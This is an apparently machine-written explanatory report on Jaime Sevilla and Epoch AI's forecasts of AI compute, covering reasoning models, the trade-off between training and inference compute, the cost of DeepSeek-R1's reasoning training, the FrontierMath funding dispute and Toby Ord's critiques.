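# Jaime Sevilla and Epoch AI on reasoning models and the scaling of inference compute

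## What reasoning models are, and how Sevilla forecast AI before them

Jaime Sevilla is the co-founder and chief executive of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that has measured and forecast the development of artificial intelligence since 2021. He has a background in mathematics and computer science, according to Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla*. During his doctorate, Sevilla was surprised that nobody was systematically tracking the inputs to AI, so he and Pablo Villalobos began a list of about a hundred important machine-learning papers, recording the size of each model and the resources used to train it. The institute grew out of that list, and its database now covers more than 3,200 systems.

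The main quantity in Sevilla's forecasting is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Epoch counts compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that Sevilla recommends comparing them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Growth of 4× a year is about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year.

### From pre-training to reasoning

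Developers build a large language model in stages. The first, and traditionally the largest, is pre-training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). In reasoning training, which comes later, they give the model hard problems, typically in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of attempt that ended in a correct answer more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has had this training and writes out its working in a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024.

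A model that answers 37 × 48 at once has to produce 1,776 in a token or two. A reasoning model might first write that 37 × 50 is 1,850, that two 37s make 74, that 1,850 less 74 is 1,776, and that the last digit looks right because 7 × 8 ends in 6. That is perhaps 60 tokens. Each token takes one pass through the model, or about 3 × 10^11 FLOP for a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. The longer answer therefore takes some 30 times the compute of the short one. Compute used to run a finished model is called inference compute.

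GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* separates inference at deployment, when a model serves a request, from inference during training, when a developer has the model spend extra compute on a task and then trains on the results. Reasoning training needs a lot of this second kind, because the model has to write out every attempt that the developer grades.

OpenAI presented o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reprints both. One plots accuracy against the compute used for training after pre-training, and the other plots it against the compute used while answering. Both show compute on a logarithmic axis, so raising accuracy steadily requires multiplying the compute again and again.

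### Sevilla's forecast in the summer of 2024

Sevilla explained how he thought about AI progress in a long interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI. The episode, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, appeared on 4 October 2024, a few weeks after o1, but it was almost certainly recorded around mid-July, two months before o1. Sevilla mentions that "just this week" the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained an equivalent of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, for about $700. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) lists Karpathy's write-up under 12 July. Sevilla also describes Epoch's work on future chip supply as unfinished, and Epoch published it in August.

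Filan asked which numbers to memorise for a quantitative sense of AI. Sevilla gave him two growth rates. The compute used to train notable models was rising about 4× a year, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by about 3× a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a yearly rise of about 12× in what researchers call effective compute.

The 4× figure is based on Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which Sevilla wrote with Edu Roldán in May 2024. They fitted exponential trends to several groups of models and found growth of 4.1× a year for notable models between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. For models that ranked in the top ten by compute when released, they preferred an estimate of 4.2× a year after 2018, with faster growth before then. As a check, they started from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and extrapolated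 at 4× a year. This gave 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 for that of December 2023. Epoch's estimates for the actual models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, were 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25.

In that analysis, Sevilla and Roldán left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of the preferred fit for frontier models, as "non-central examples of modern machine learning". Both were game-playing systems that learned by reinforcement learning and used most of their training compute to generate data through simulated games. Including them lowered the best fit for recent growth to 3.3× a year. The exclusion looks different in hindsight, but it was reasonable in May 2024, when pre-training used nearly all of the compute for training frontier models.

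Most of the growth came from increased spending. Sevilla told Filan that machine learning hardware was improving only about 35% a year at a fixed numerical precision, and that longer training runs and lower-precision arithmetic added a little. Because the growth depended so heavily on spending, he expected it to slow at some point, since an industry cannot quadruple its inputs every year in an economy that grows 3%.

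For the 3× figure he relied on Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a paper he co-wrote. They took some 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on standard text-prediction tests and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and its quantity of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error, E is the part of the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. To model progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a 2023 model has a lower error than a 2015 one with the same parameters and data. The compute needed for a fixed score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency grew about 2.8× per year, with an interval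 of roughly 1.8× to 5.3×.

The 3× estimate was uncertain, as Sevilla acknowledged. The model behind it assumes that an innovation helps equally at every scale, which he called "arguably unrealistic". The Karpathy anecdote, which he offered as an illustration, suggests a slightly lower figure. A fall from about $100,000 to $700 over five years is 2.7× a year, and taking out 35% a year for cheaper hardware leaves about 2× for algorithms and data. Most later work suggests a higher figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, gives estimates that are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for a yearly fall of tenfold or more, possibly due mostly to better data. Most importantly for this report, Ho and colleagues deliberately studied only pre-training, leaving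 out "post-training enhancements" such as chain-of-thought prompting and search.

Sevilla expected training runs of about 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. Training compute would reach that level if it kept growing 4× a year, and a rough count of chips gave him a similar ceiling. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, was making on the order of a million Nvidia H100 chips a year. Each performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a 100-day run lasts about 10^7 seconds, so a year's production could supply one run of 10^28 FLOP. He thought production could quite plausibly rise tenfold, which would allow a run of 10^29 FLOP.

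Epoch AI's August report, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, put the feasible scale of a training run at 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Power was likely to be the first constraint, with a single large campus able to support between 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and chip manufacturing the second, at 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. Data and the unavoidable delays inside a training run would allow larger runs. The report left open whether developers would spend the necessary hundreds of billions of dollars.

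### Scale as a predictor, and its limits

Sevilla put so much weight on compute because he considered the scale of models "one of the best predictors that we have of performance". He and Roldán attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale. The relationship was close enough for Epoch to estimate a model's compute from its performance. Google did not disclose how much compute went into Gemini Ultra, so Epoch made one estimate from the hardware Google probably had and another from the scale that would normally produce the model's benchmark scores. The two roughly agreed, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, though Sevilla warned that this could be off by a factor of five.

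Inferring training compute from scores in this way assumes that models with similar training compute get similar scores. A model that raised its scores by writing longer answers would look larger than it was.

Sevilla was far less confident about what models at any particular scale could do. Filan raised an earlier Epoch calculation, the Direct Approach, which estimates the compute at which a model's writing would be indistinguishable from a human's. Filan read it as putting human-level AI between 10^30 and 3 × 10^35 FLOP. Sevilla treated this as an upper bound, because useful writing is easier to produce than perfect mimicry, and cautioned against taking the numbers very seriously. He said it was still a "huge open question" what a model trained with 10^28 FLOP could do.

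He set his own range by ruling out the extremes. Models had already nearly reached 10^26 FLOP, and he did not think AI that could participate in the economy "as a fellow worker" was right on the horizon. For the upper end, he started from researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate that rerunning evolution would need around 10^40 FLOP, and he thought current techniques could probably do better than evolution. His resulting distribution was "pretty uniform between 10^26 and 10^36".

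Taken literally, this puts about a tenth of the probability on each order of magnitude, and a run of 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would cover three of the ten, or about 30%. Sevilla did not state that figure and prefaced the range with a "maybe", so the 30% shows how uncertain he was and should not count as a forecast for 2030. Better algorithms would also shift the range down over time.

Public text could not supply enough training data for much of the range. Sevilla and Filan estimated the limit on air using DeepMind's "Chinchilla" rule of thumb, which calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. They assumed the indexed web holds 400 trillion tokens, enough for a model with 20 trillion parameters. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training that model would take roughly 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Sevilla did not expect scaling to stop there, partly because models might generate training data themselves.

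### Trading training compute for inference compute

Epoch had already considered how much compute should go to inference. In the interview, Sevilla discussed an argument by his colleague Ege Erdil, set out in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, that AI companies should use about as much compute to run models as to train them. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training allows a tenth of the inference at the same quality, the company can use 10 units for each, reducing its total from 101 to 20. More generally, if β orders of magnitude of extra training save α orders of magnitude of inference, the split that minimizes total compute gives training a share of α/(α + β). The two amounts differ greatly only if one of α and β is much larger than the other. Sevilla found the argument neat but wanted more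 evidence before relying on it. He thought an equal split was plausible at OpenAI but doubted that Meta had one.

The exchange rates came from *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a July 2023 report by Villalobos and David Atkinson. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) had already given evidence of such a trade from experiments with the board game Hex. Villalobos and Atkinson collected results for several techniques and estimated how far each could shift compute between training and inference at constant performance. The figures below, in orders of magnitude, are the widest spans they found, as Erdil reprinted them.

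| Technique | What it involves | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the scaling policy | Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Looking ahead through more lines of play in a game | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning | Removing parameters that contribute little | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Generating many answers and testing each automatically | 3 | 6 |
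| Repeated sampling, costly checking | The same, without an easy test | 1 | 1.45 |
| Chain of thought | Writing out intermediate steps | no estimate | no estimate |

Their rule of thumb was that a technique can reduce either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude while increasing the other by somewhat more than one.

GPT-3 can illustrate this trade. Its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 3 × 10^14. If the rate for repeated sampling with answers that are hard to check applied, training would take only 3 × 10^22 FLOP, but each answer would take 28 times as much compute, or about 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP. The developer would save 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP on training and use up that saving after about 33 million answers. A research team that wants a few thousand answers would therefore save a lot of compute, while a service with 300 million queries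 a day would use more compute overall in under three hours.

Villalobos and Atkinson likewise concluded that companies would sell versions of their models that were cheap to run and reserve more capable versions, which used more inference compute, for internal use or a few customers. They thought extra inference compute could in some cases match the effect of 100 times more training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

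Each technique allows the trade only within a limited span, and for tree search that span shrinks to nothing as play approaches perfection. Techniques that work by the same mechanism interfere with each other, so Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to yield two or three orders of magnitude at most. They made an exception for tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programs that must pass automatic tests or formal mathematical proofs, but they did not expect many economically important tasks to be like that.

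The rule of thumb has held up reasonably well on newer models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared benchmark results across bands of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best models in one band needed 1.6 million tokens, while those with ten times the training compute needed about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is closer to 1.2. Either value fits "somewhat more than one". The comparison is crude because models in different bands also differ in age and design. Returns to extra tokens diminished in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget.

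Villalobos and Atkinson gave no exchange rate for chain of thought, the technique that reasoning models rely on. In 2023 developers mostly either used it or did not, so there was no range of intensities to measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss models now offer such a range, with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Ruiloba Portilla found that their scores usually rose with the number of tokens, though by very different amounts. The larger of the two models gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench.

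## First responses to o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, late 2024 to early 2025

After o1 came out, Sevilla recorded a conversation with his colleagues Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil for the first episode of Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*. Epoch AI published it on 17 January 2025, three days before DeepSeek released R1. Besiroglu recalled the 2023 report on trading training compute for inference compute. As he remembered it, 100 times more inference could match the gain from 10 times more pre-training. He thought o1 had "really validated" the point, and Sevilla agreed.

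o1 supports only part of this. It was good evidence that a language model can keep gaining from longer chains of thought, which the 2023 report had thought likely. It was much weaker evidence for the exchange rate, which the report had put closer to one for one than to Besiroglu's two for one, and had not estimated for chain of thought at all. OpenAI's charts did not compare o1 with models that had more pre-training. o1 had also gone through reasoning training, so its gains came from two changes at once.

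### Sevilla's forecast and the feedback loop

o1 did not change Sevilla's forecast for training. He still expected the compute frontier to reach 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by the end of the decade, as large a jump as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He was "pretty confident" that developers could do it if they were willing to pay. A run of GPT-4's class needed 15 to 30 megawatts, and he thought more efficient chips and longer runs would hold the increase in power to a factor of 200 or 250.

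Finding enough data was harder. Training compute grows roughly with the square of the data, so 10,000 times the compute requires about 100 times the data. Sevilla thought developers could get five times as much text by crawling the web more thoroughly, and another factor of four or five by training on each text several times. Together these give about 25 times the data, leaving a factor of four to find. Images and video might supply some of it, though he was "not super convinced" that they would make models better at reasoning about the world. He had more faith in synthetic data, which models write themselves using inference compute. He had already raised this idea with Filan in the summer.

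Sevilla's argument started from two facts. A model can learn from another model's outputs, which researchers call distillation, and a model produces better outputs when it thinks for longer. A developer can therefore give its best model plenty of inference compute and have it write perhaps 100 answers to each problem. A second model picks out the best answer or, in mathematics, a program checks which answers are correct. The developer then trains the next model on the answers that passed. The new model learns to produce directly what the old one reached only after long thought and many failures, and the developer can repeat the cycle with the new model. Sevilla noted that Meta had already done this with code after pre-training, and he expected it to work for pre-training too.

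Erdil was concerned about how much compute it would take to generate training data. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so generation uses more compute than training once a developer discards more than two-thirds of what the model writes. If the developer keeps one answer in 100, generation takes 97% of the compute, and a run with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would use only about 300 times GPT-4's compute to train on the data. Erdil cited as a precedent the line of work that began with AlphaGo, in which generating the data had taken about 100 times as much compute as training on it. Sevilla and Roldán had left some of that work out of their preferred trend.

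He also answered his own objection. Nobody becomes a good chess player or programmer only by watching others, and people seem to learn much more from practice. If a model likewise learns much more from its own checked attempts than from web text, a developer needs far fewer of those attempts. Erdil pointed to Google DeepMind, which had recently come very close to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems trained on synthetic data. He doubted that pre-training could have done this even with 100 or 1,000 times the resources. Sevilla agreed and said this was why he was optimistic about synthetic data. But Erdil had called it a hope, and formal proof is about the most favourable case for synthetic data, since a computer can check every step.

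### o3 and FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3, its next reasoning model, on 20 December 2024. Its most striking result was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch had announced the month before. o3 scored 25.2%, against 2.0% for the best earlier result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The median expectation at Epoch, as reported in the podcast, was that AI would solve many of these problems by the end of the decade. By OpenAI's figures, o3 had solved a quarter of the set before the episode was released.

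OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this and that most people assumed only Epoch would hold the answers. Besiroglu and Sevilla responded on 23 January 2025 with Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would keep back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

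Besiroglu and Sevilla accepted that Epoch should have told contributors more. The contract barred Epoch from publicly naming OpenAI without its permission, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even without training on them, a developer that has the problems and solutions can use them to choose between versions of a model. The 50 held-back problems did not safeguard the December score either, because Epoch was still finalizing the set in late January.

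On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own result for o3, about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) cites the gap between this and OpenAI's figure as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. The two numbers could both be right, because a reasoning model's score depends on how long it is allowed to think and what tools it has. Epoch AI, for example, lets models run Python code and specifies the reasoning effort. Even 10% was several times the previous best, so o3 was a real improvement, but OpenAI's figure probably overstated the performance users would get from the released model.

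The FrontierMath note comes closest to discussing o3 of anything Sevilla signed for Epoch at the time. Epoch AI's list of his publications has no article from early 2025 specifically about o1, o3 or R1. The next item on the list is GATE, a model of the economics of automation, which he and eight others published in March. His colleagues Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote the detailed early analyses in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch's.

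### What R1's reasoning training cost

R1 roughly matched o1 on benchmarks and cost users about a thirtieth as much. Its release sent US stocks down sharply. Many people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil argued that the published figures were plausible and estimated the cost of reasoning training, which DeepSeek had not published.

R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Erdil put the cost at $5.3 million, assuming $2 an hour for each chip.

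The first phase of reasoning training produced an intermediate model, R1-Zero. At each step the model wrote a group of answers to every question in a batch, and DeepSeek scored each answer against the average for its group, so that the failures counted in training too. Erdil took the number of steps and the average length of an answer from DeepSeek's charts. For the number of questions and answers he had to borrow the settings of an earlier DeepSeek model, and he named this as the biggest uncertainty:

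8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2 × 10^12 tokens

He allowed 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, half for writing the answers and half for learning from them. At that rate, two trillion tokens take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the compute for pre-training, or about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as before. The price DeepSeek charged for V3's output gave a similar estimate of $600,000 to $2.2 million for writing the answers alone. Later phases might have doubled the total, but the batches might also have been smaller than he assumed, so he kept $1 million as his estimate for everything after V3 and thought it was equally likely to be too high or too low.

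Erdil's estimate was too high. DeepSeek disclosed the cost in September 2025, when *Nature* published its peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The supplementary information gives a total of 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, the rate Erdil had used.

| | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's figures |
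|---|---|---|
| Steps for R1-Zero | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Cost of R1-Zero | about $1 million | $202,000 |
| Cost of everything after V3 | about $1 million | $294,000 |

Erdil's total was a little over three times too high, which is respectable for an estimate of this kind, but it came that close partly because two errors offset each other. He overestimated the number of answers by a factor of about 100, and he wrongly assumed that the chips would work about as efficiently as in pre-training. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, R1-Zero's training took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. At pre-training efficiency, 512 chips running for 198 hours would have delivered about 20 times that. Erdil had considered a fivefold drop in efficiency and dismissed it as unrealistic. Even if the answers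 were twice as long, the gap would still be about tenfold.

R1-Zero's reasoning training took about 0.2% of the FLOP used to pre-train V3 and cost nearly 4% as much. Erdil's main conclusion, that reasoning training had been cheap next to pre-training, was therefore right by a wider margin than he thought. Guo and colleagues report that the training raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 15.6% to 77.9%.

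The $294,000 excludes the cost of V3, staff and earlier experiments, and Erdil thought that having a base model as good as V3 was most of the difficulty. V3 may also have benefited from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges in its supplement that V3's pre-training text included many web pages with answers written by those models, and a good deal of worked reasoning. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall, could not be completely sure of this, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the method probably worked without such examples.

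R1 was also a small working example of Sevilla's loop. After the first phases, DeepSeek had the model write many more solutions, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned the original V3 on about 600,000 of them, together with 200,000 samples of other kinds. Creating the fine-tuning data cost only $10,000. Erdil's worry about generation mattered little at this scale, and during reinforcement learning DeepSeek used the failed answers as well as the successful ones, so it threw little away. But the whole fine-tuning set came to perhaps 6 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for pre-training. R1 therefore provides very little evidence on whether synthetic data can fill the gap in pre-training data that Sevilla had in mind.

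### Faster progress, but where?

If $1 million of reasoning training could do this much, developers could afford far more of it. Erdil expected progress to speed up in 2025 partly for this reason and partly because models would get larger. In Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up*, he expected a new generation of models, each trained with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP on around 100,000 H100 chips and with perhaps ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-4o. That is about 15 times GPT-4's compute two years after GPT-4, which almost exactly matches Sevilla's figure of 4× a year.

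In an early 2025 article for Epoch AI, Barnett predicted improvement in what he called pure reasoning tasks, where the pre-training data already contains much of the relevant knowledge and a computer can easily check a solution. Reinforcement learning needs a great many graded attempts. A proof assistant (a program that verifies mathematical proofs) can grade attempts with very little computation, while a robot arm may need several minutes for a single attempt.

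He therefore expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics quite soon, and gave a roughly 3-in-5 chance that it would surpass the best mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. By this he meant that an AI given 30 days to find a correct proof or disproof of an arbitrary mathematical statement would succeed more often than any individual human given the same time. He compared the situation to the years just before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when DeepMind scaled up compute and surprised most forecasters.

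Barnett expected AI that reliably operates a computer to arrive significantly later, and did not think reasoning models would automate all of AI research within a few years. He gave the example of video editing, where anyone can read how to use the software, but a good editor's judgement is hardly written down anywhere and a person has to spend time checking whether an edit works. Erdil had reached a similar view in the podcast, arguing that a new employee learns a job from a few months of limited experience, whereas models need far more examples and often repeat an approach that has just failed. He guessed that developers would never really fix this and would instead compensate with far more resources, which would take longer.

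R1's results fit Barnett's distinction well. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. Between V3 and R1, the score on AIME rose from 39.2% to 79.8%, while the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rose from 42.0% to 49.2%. The results give less support to Barnett's suggestion that using a second model as the judge could extend the method to legal writing or financial modelling. When DeepSeek used a model to grade helpfulness, R1 got higher grades while its programming got worse. Guo and colleagues limited such grading to the last 400 steps of training and regard the problem as unsolved.

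### Would inference upset the balance?

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested in the Forethought paper of February 2025 that reasoning models might leave more room for smaller companies. Selling a language model had been like selling software, with a large development cost and a small cost for each extra customer, which favours a few big companies. Each customer would cost much more to serve if pre-training was reaching its limits and the next two orders of magnitude of compute went into answering users' questions. Ord also described an opposite possibility, in which developers use most of their inference compute internally to train better models, much as in Sevilla's loop.

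Barnett thought neither was likely. He relied on Erdil's earlier argument for a roughly even split between training and inference compute, and saw reasoning models as one more technique for trading one against the other. Longer thinking makes it worthwhile to use more compute to serve users, and synthetic data makes it worthwhile to use more for development. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out, but called the guess speculative and said he would revise it as evidence came in.

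Besiroglu's exchange rate offers a rough check. If 10 times more training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of 100, Erdil's formula gives training two-thirds of the total and inference one-third. This split is uneven, but Ord described a much larger shift. Inference would take 90% only if developers needed nine orders of magnitude more training compute to cut inference compute by one order of magnitude. Erdil also said in the podcast that, by Epoch's estimates, the labs' spending on training and inference was of the same order of magnitude.

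But the formula assumes that more training always improves performance. Ord's scenario starts from the possibility that this is no longer true, or soon won't be. If further training brought almost nothing, the exchange rate would become as lopsided as his scenario requires, and past techniques would be a poor guide. Barnett's argument from precedent does not settle whether this would happen, which depends on whether pre-training had really stalled and how far developers could scale reasoning training in its place.

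## How far reasoning training can scale: the estimates of 2025 and their critics

In May 2025, Epoch AI researcher Josh You estimated in the organization's newsletter how much further reasoning training could scale. He compared its growth with that of the compute frontier, meaning the total training compute of the largest runs. OpenAI had used about ten times as much reasoning compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier, while the frontier was growing about 4× a year. Reasoning training is one part of a training run, so its compute cannot grow faster than the total for long. He expected it to reach the frontier perhaps within a year. After that it would grow about 4× a year with the frontier, and progress in reasoning models might slow.

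His figures give roughly that date. He used Erdil's estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1 as a rough guide to o1, because the two models had similar scores, and he put the frontier above 10^26. The gap is 2.2 orders of magnitude. If reasoning training grows 10× every four months (3.0 orders of magnitude a year) and the frontier grows 4× a year (0.6), the gap shrinks by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year and closes in about 11 months.

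A starting point three times lower adds only two and a half months. Erdil's estimate was about 100 times too high in FLOP but much closer in chip-hours, so the two measures give different dates. The frontier is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Assumption | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Months to close |
|---|---|---|
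| You's figures | 2.2 | 11 |
| Starting point three times lower | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| Frontier at Grok-3's level | 2.9 | 14 |
| Reasoning compute grows 10× every five months | 2.2 | 15 |
| R1-Zero counted in chip-hours | 2.9 | 15 |
| R1-Zero counted in FLOP, from DeepSeek's figures | 4.2 | 21 |

Counting from o1's full release in December 2024, these dates run from November 2025 to September 2026.

The growth rate is the weakest input, because it comes from a single step between two models. Josh You read it off a chart in OpenAI's launch video for o3, and the presenters did not explain the horizontal axis. He inferred that the axis showed only reasoning compute, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pre-training.

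These are rates of growth in compute, though some press reports presented them as growth in the models' performance. On OpenAI's chart, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the score.

Josh You looked for other clues to the scale of reasoning training. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had taken 140,000 chip-hours, or about 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train its original base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had taken less than 10^20 FLOP, under 0.01%. Neither is a good guide to o3, because both had first been trained on reasoning written by other models, Nvidia's on R1's and Microsoft's on that of OpenAI's o3-mini. You also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had written in January that spending $1 million on this stage instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were racing to spend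 hundreds of millions. At DeepSeek's costs, that much money buys more than 10^26 FLOP. He took the remark as a sign that reasoning runs were still well below the frontier, though he could not tell whether Amodei had any particular model in mind.

He did not think more chips would be enough. Developers might not find or generate enough varied problems with checkable answers. Working out which problems and rewards work might take many parallel experiments, which could cost far more than the final run. It was also "highly uncertain" how well the training would carry over to areas beyond mathematics and code. But he allowed that better data and algorithms might have produced most of the progress so far, in which case reasoning models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed.

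### What reasoning was worth in pre-training compute

In the summer of 2025, also in Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of one company's models. They then took a reasoning model, found the compute at which the curve reached its score, and divided that by the compute of the model it was probably built on.

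The gain from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA Diamond was about 9×. Ho and Berg made the same estimate on MATH Level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, and on a mock AIME. They compared GPT-4o with several versions of o1 and with o3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of around 10×. They estimated that the reasoning models had probably needed less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with.

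The pairs are partly guesswork, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Ho and Berg also had few data points and ignored other improvements in algorithms, which could make their estimate too low. The gain also depends heavily on the test. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on the imitation AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg could compare showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning seemed to help little with creative writing or with guessing where someone had taken a photograph. A tenfold gain is therefore a fair estimate for mathematics and science questions, but not for language models in general.

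Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so the 10× gain does not measure training alone. Anthropic lets users switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the two effects. They attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, an even split of 10× is about 3× for each.

### Ord's case that longer answers did most of the work

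Toby Ord thought this split overstated training's contribution. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers about twice as long as its predecessor's. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) corrected for this with Epoch's data. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it the older model scored at the same length. He attributed that gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

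| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Imitation AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's correction is an improvement, but the shares depend on how one divides the credit between training and longer answers. The 28 points on MATH Level 5 needed both the longer answers and the training that taught the model to use them, as Ord acknowledges, yet his method credits all of them to length. However the credit is divided, a developer pays for training once but pays for answers up to 30 times as long whenever someone uses the model at that level.

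Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's two charts for o1 to compare the returns from scaling reasoning training and inference. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but multiplying reasoning training compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second gain is about half the first, the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude, so reasoning training compute would have to rise 10,000× to match a 100× increase in inference compute.

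The figure of 10,000 is rounded up. A rise of 33 points over two orders of magnitude is 16.5 points per order, so a rise of 60 points takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,000×. OpenAI's later chart for o1 and o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, which gives about 7,000× for the same 60-point gain. Both charts support Ord's general finding, but they cover only one kind of test at one company.

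Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as his rule predicts for a tenfold increase in reasoning compute. The same threefold difference between o3 and GPT-5 is much weaker support for the rule, because he did not know GPT-5's reasoning compute and inferred a tenfold increase from the rule itself.

Ord thought reasoning training had still brought gains for little extra compute because it started from almost none. A tenfold increase that takes reasoning training from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once reasoning training equals pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one by nearly ten. Ord expected "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5 before further scaling required large increases in total compute.

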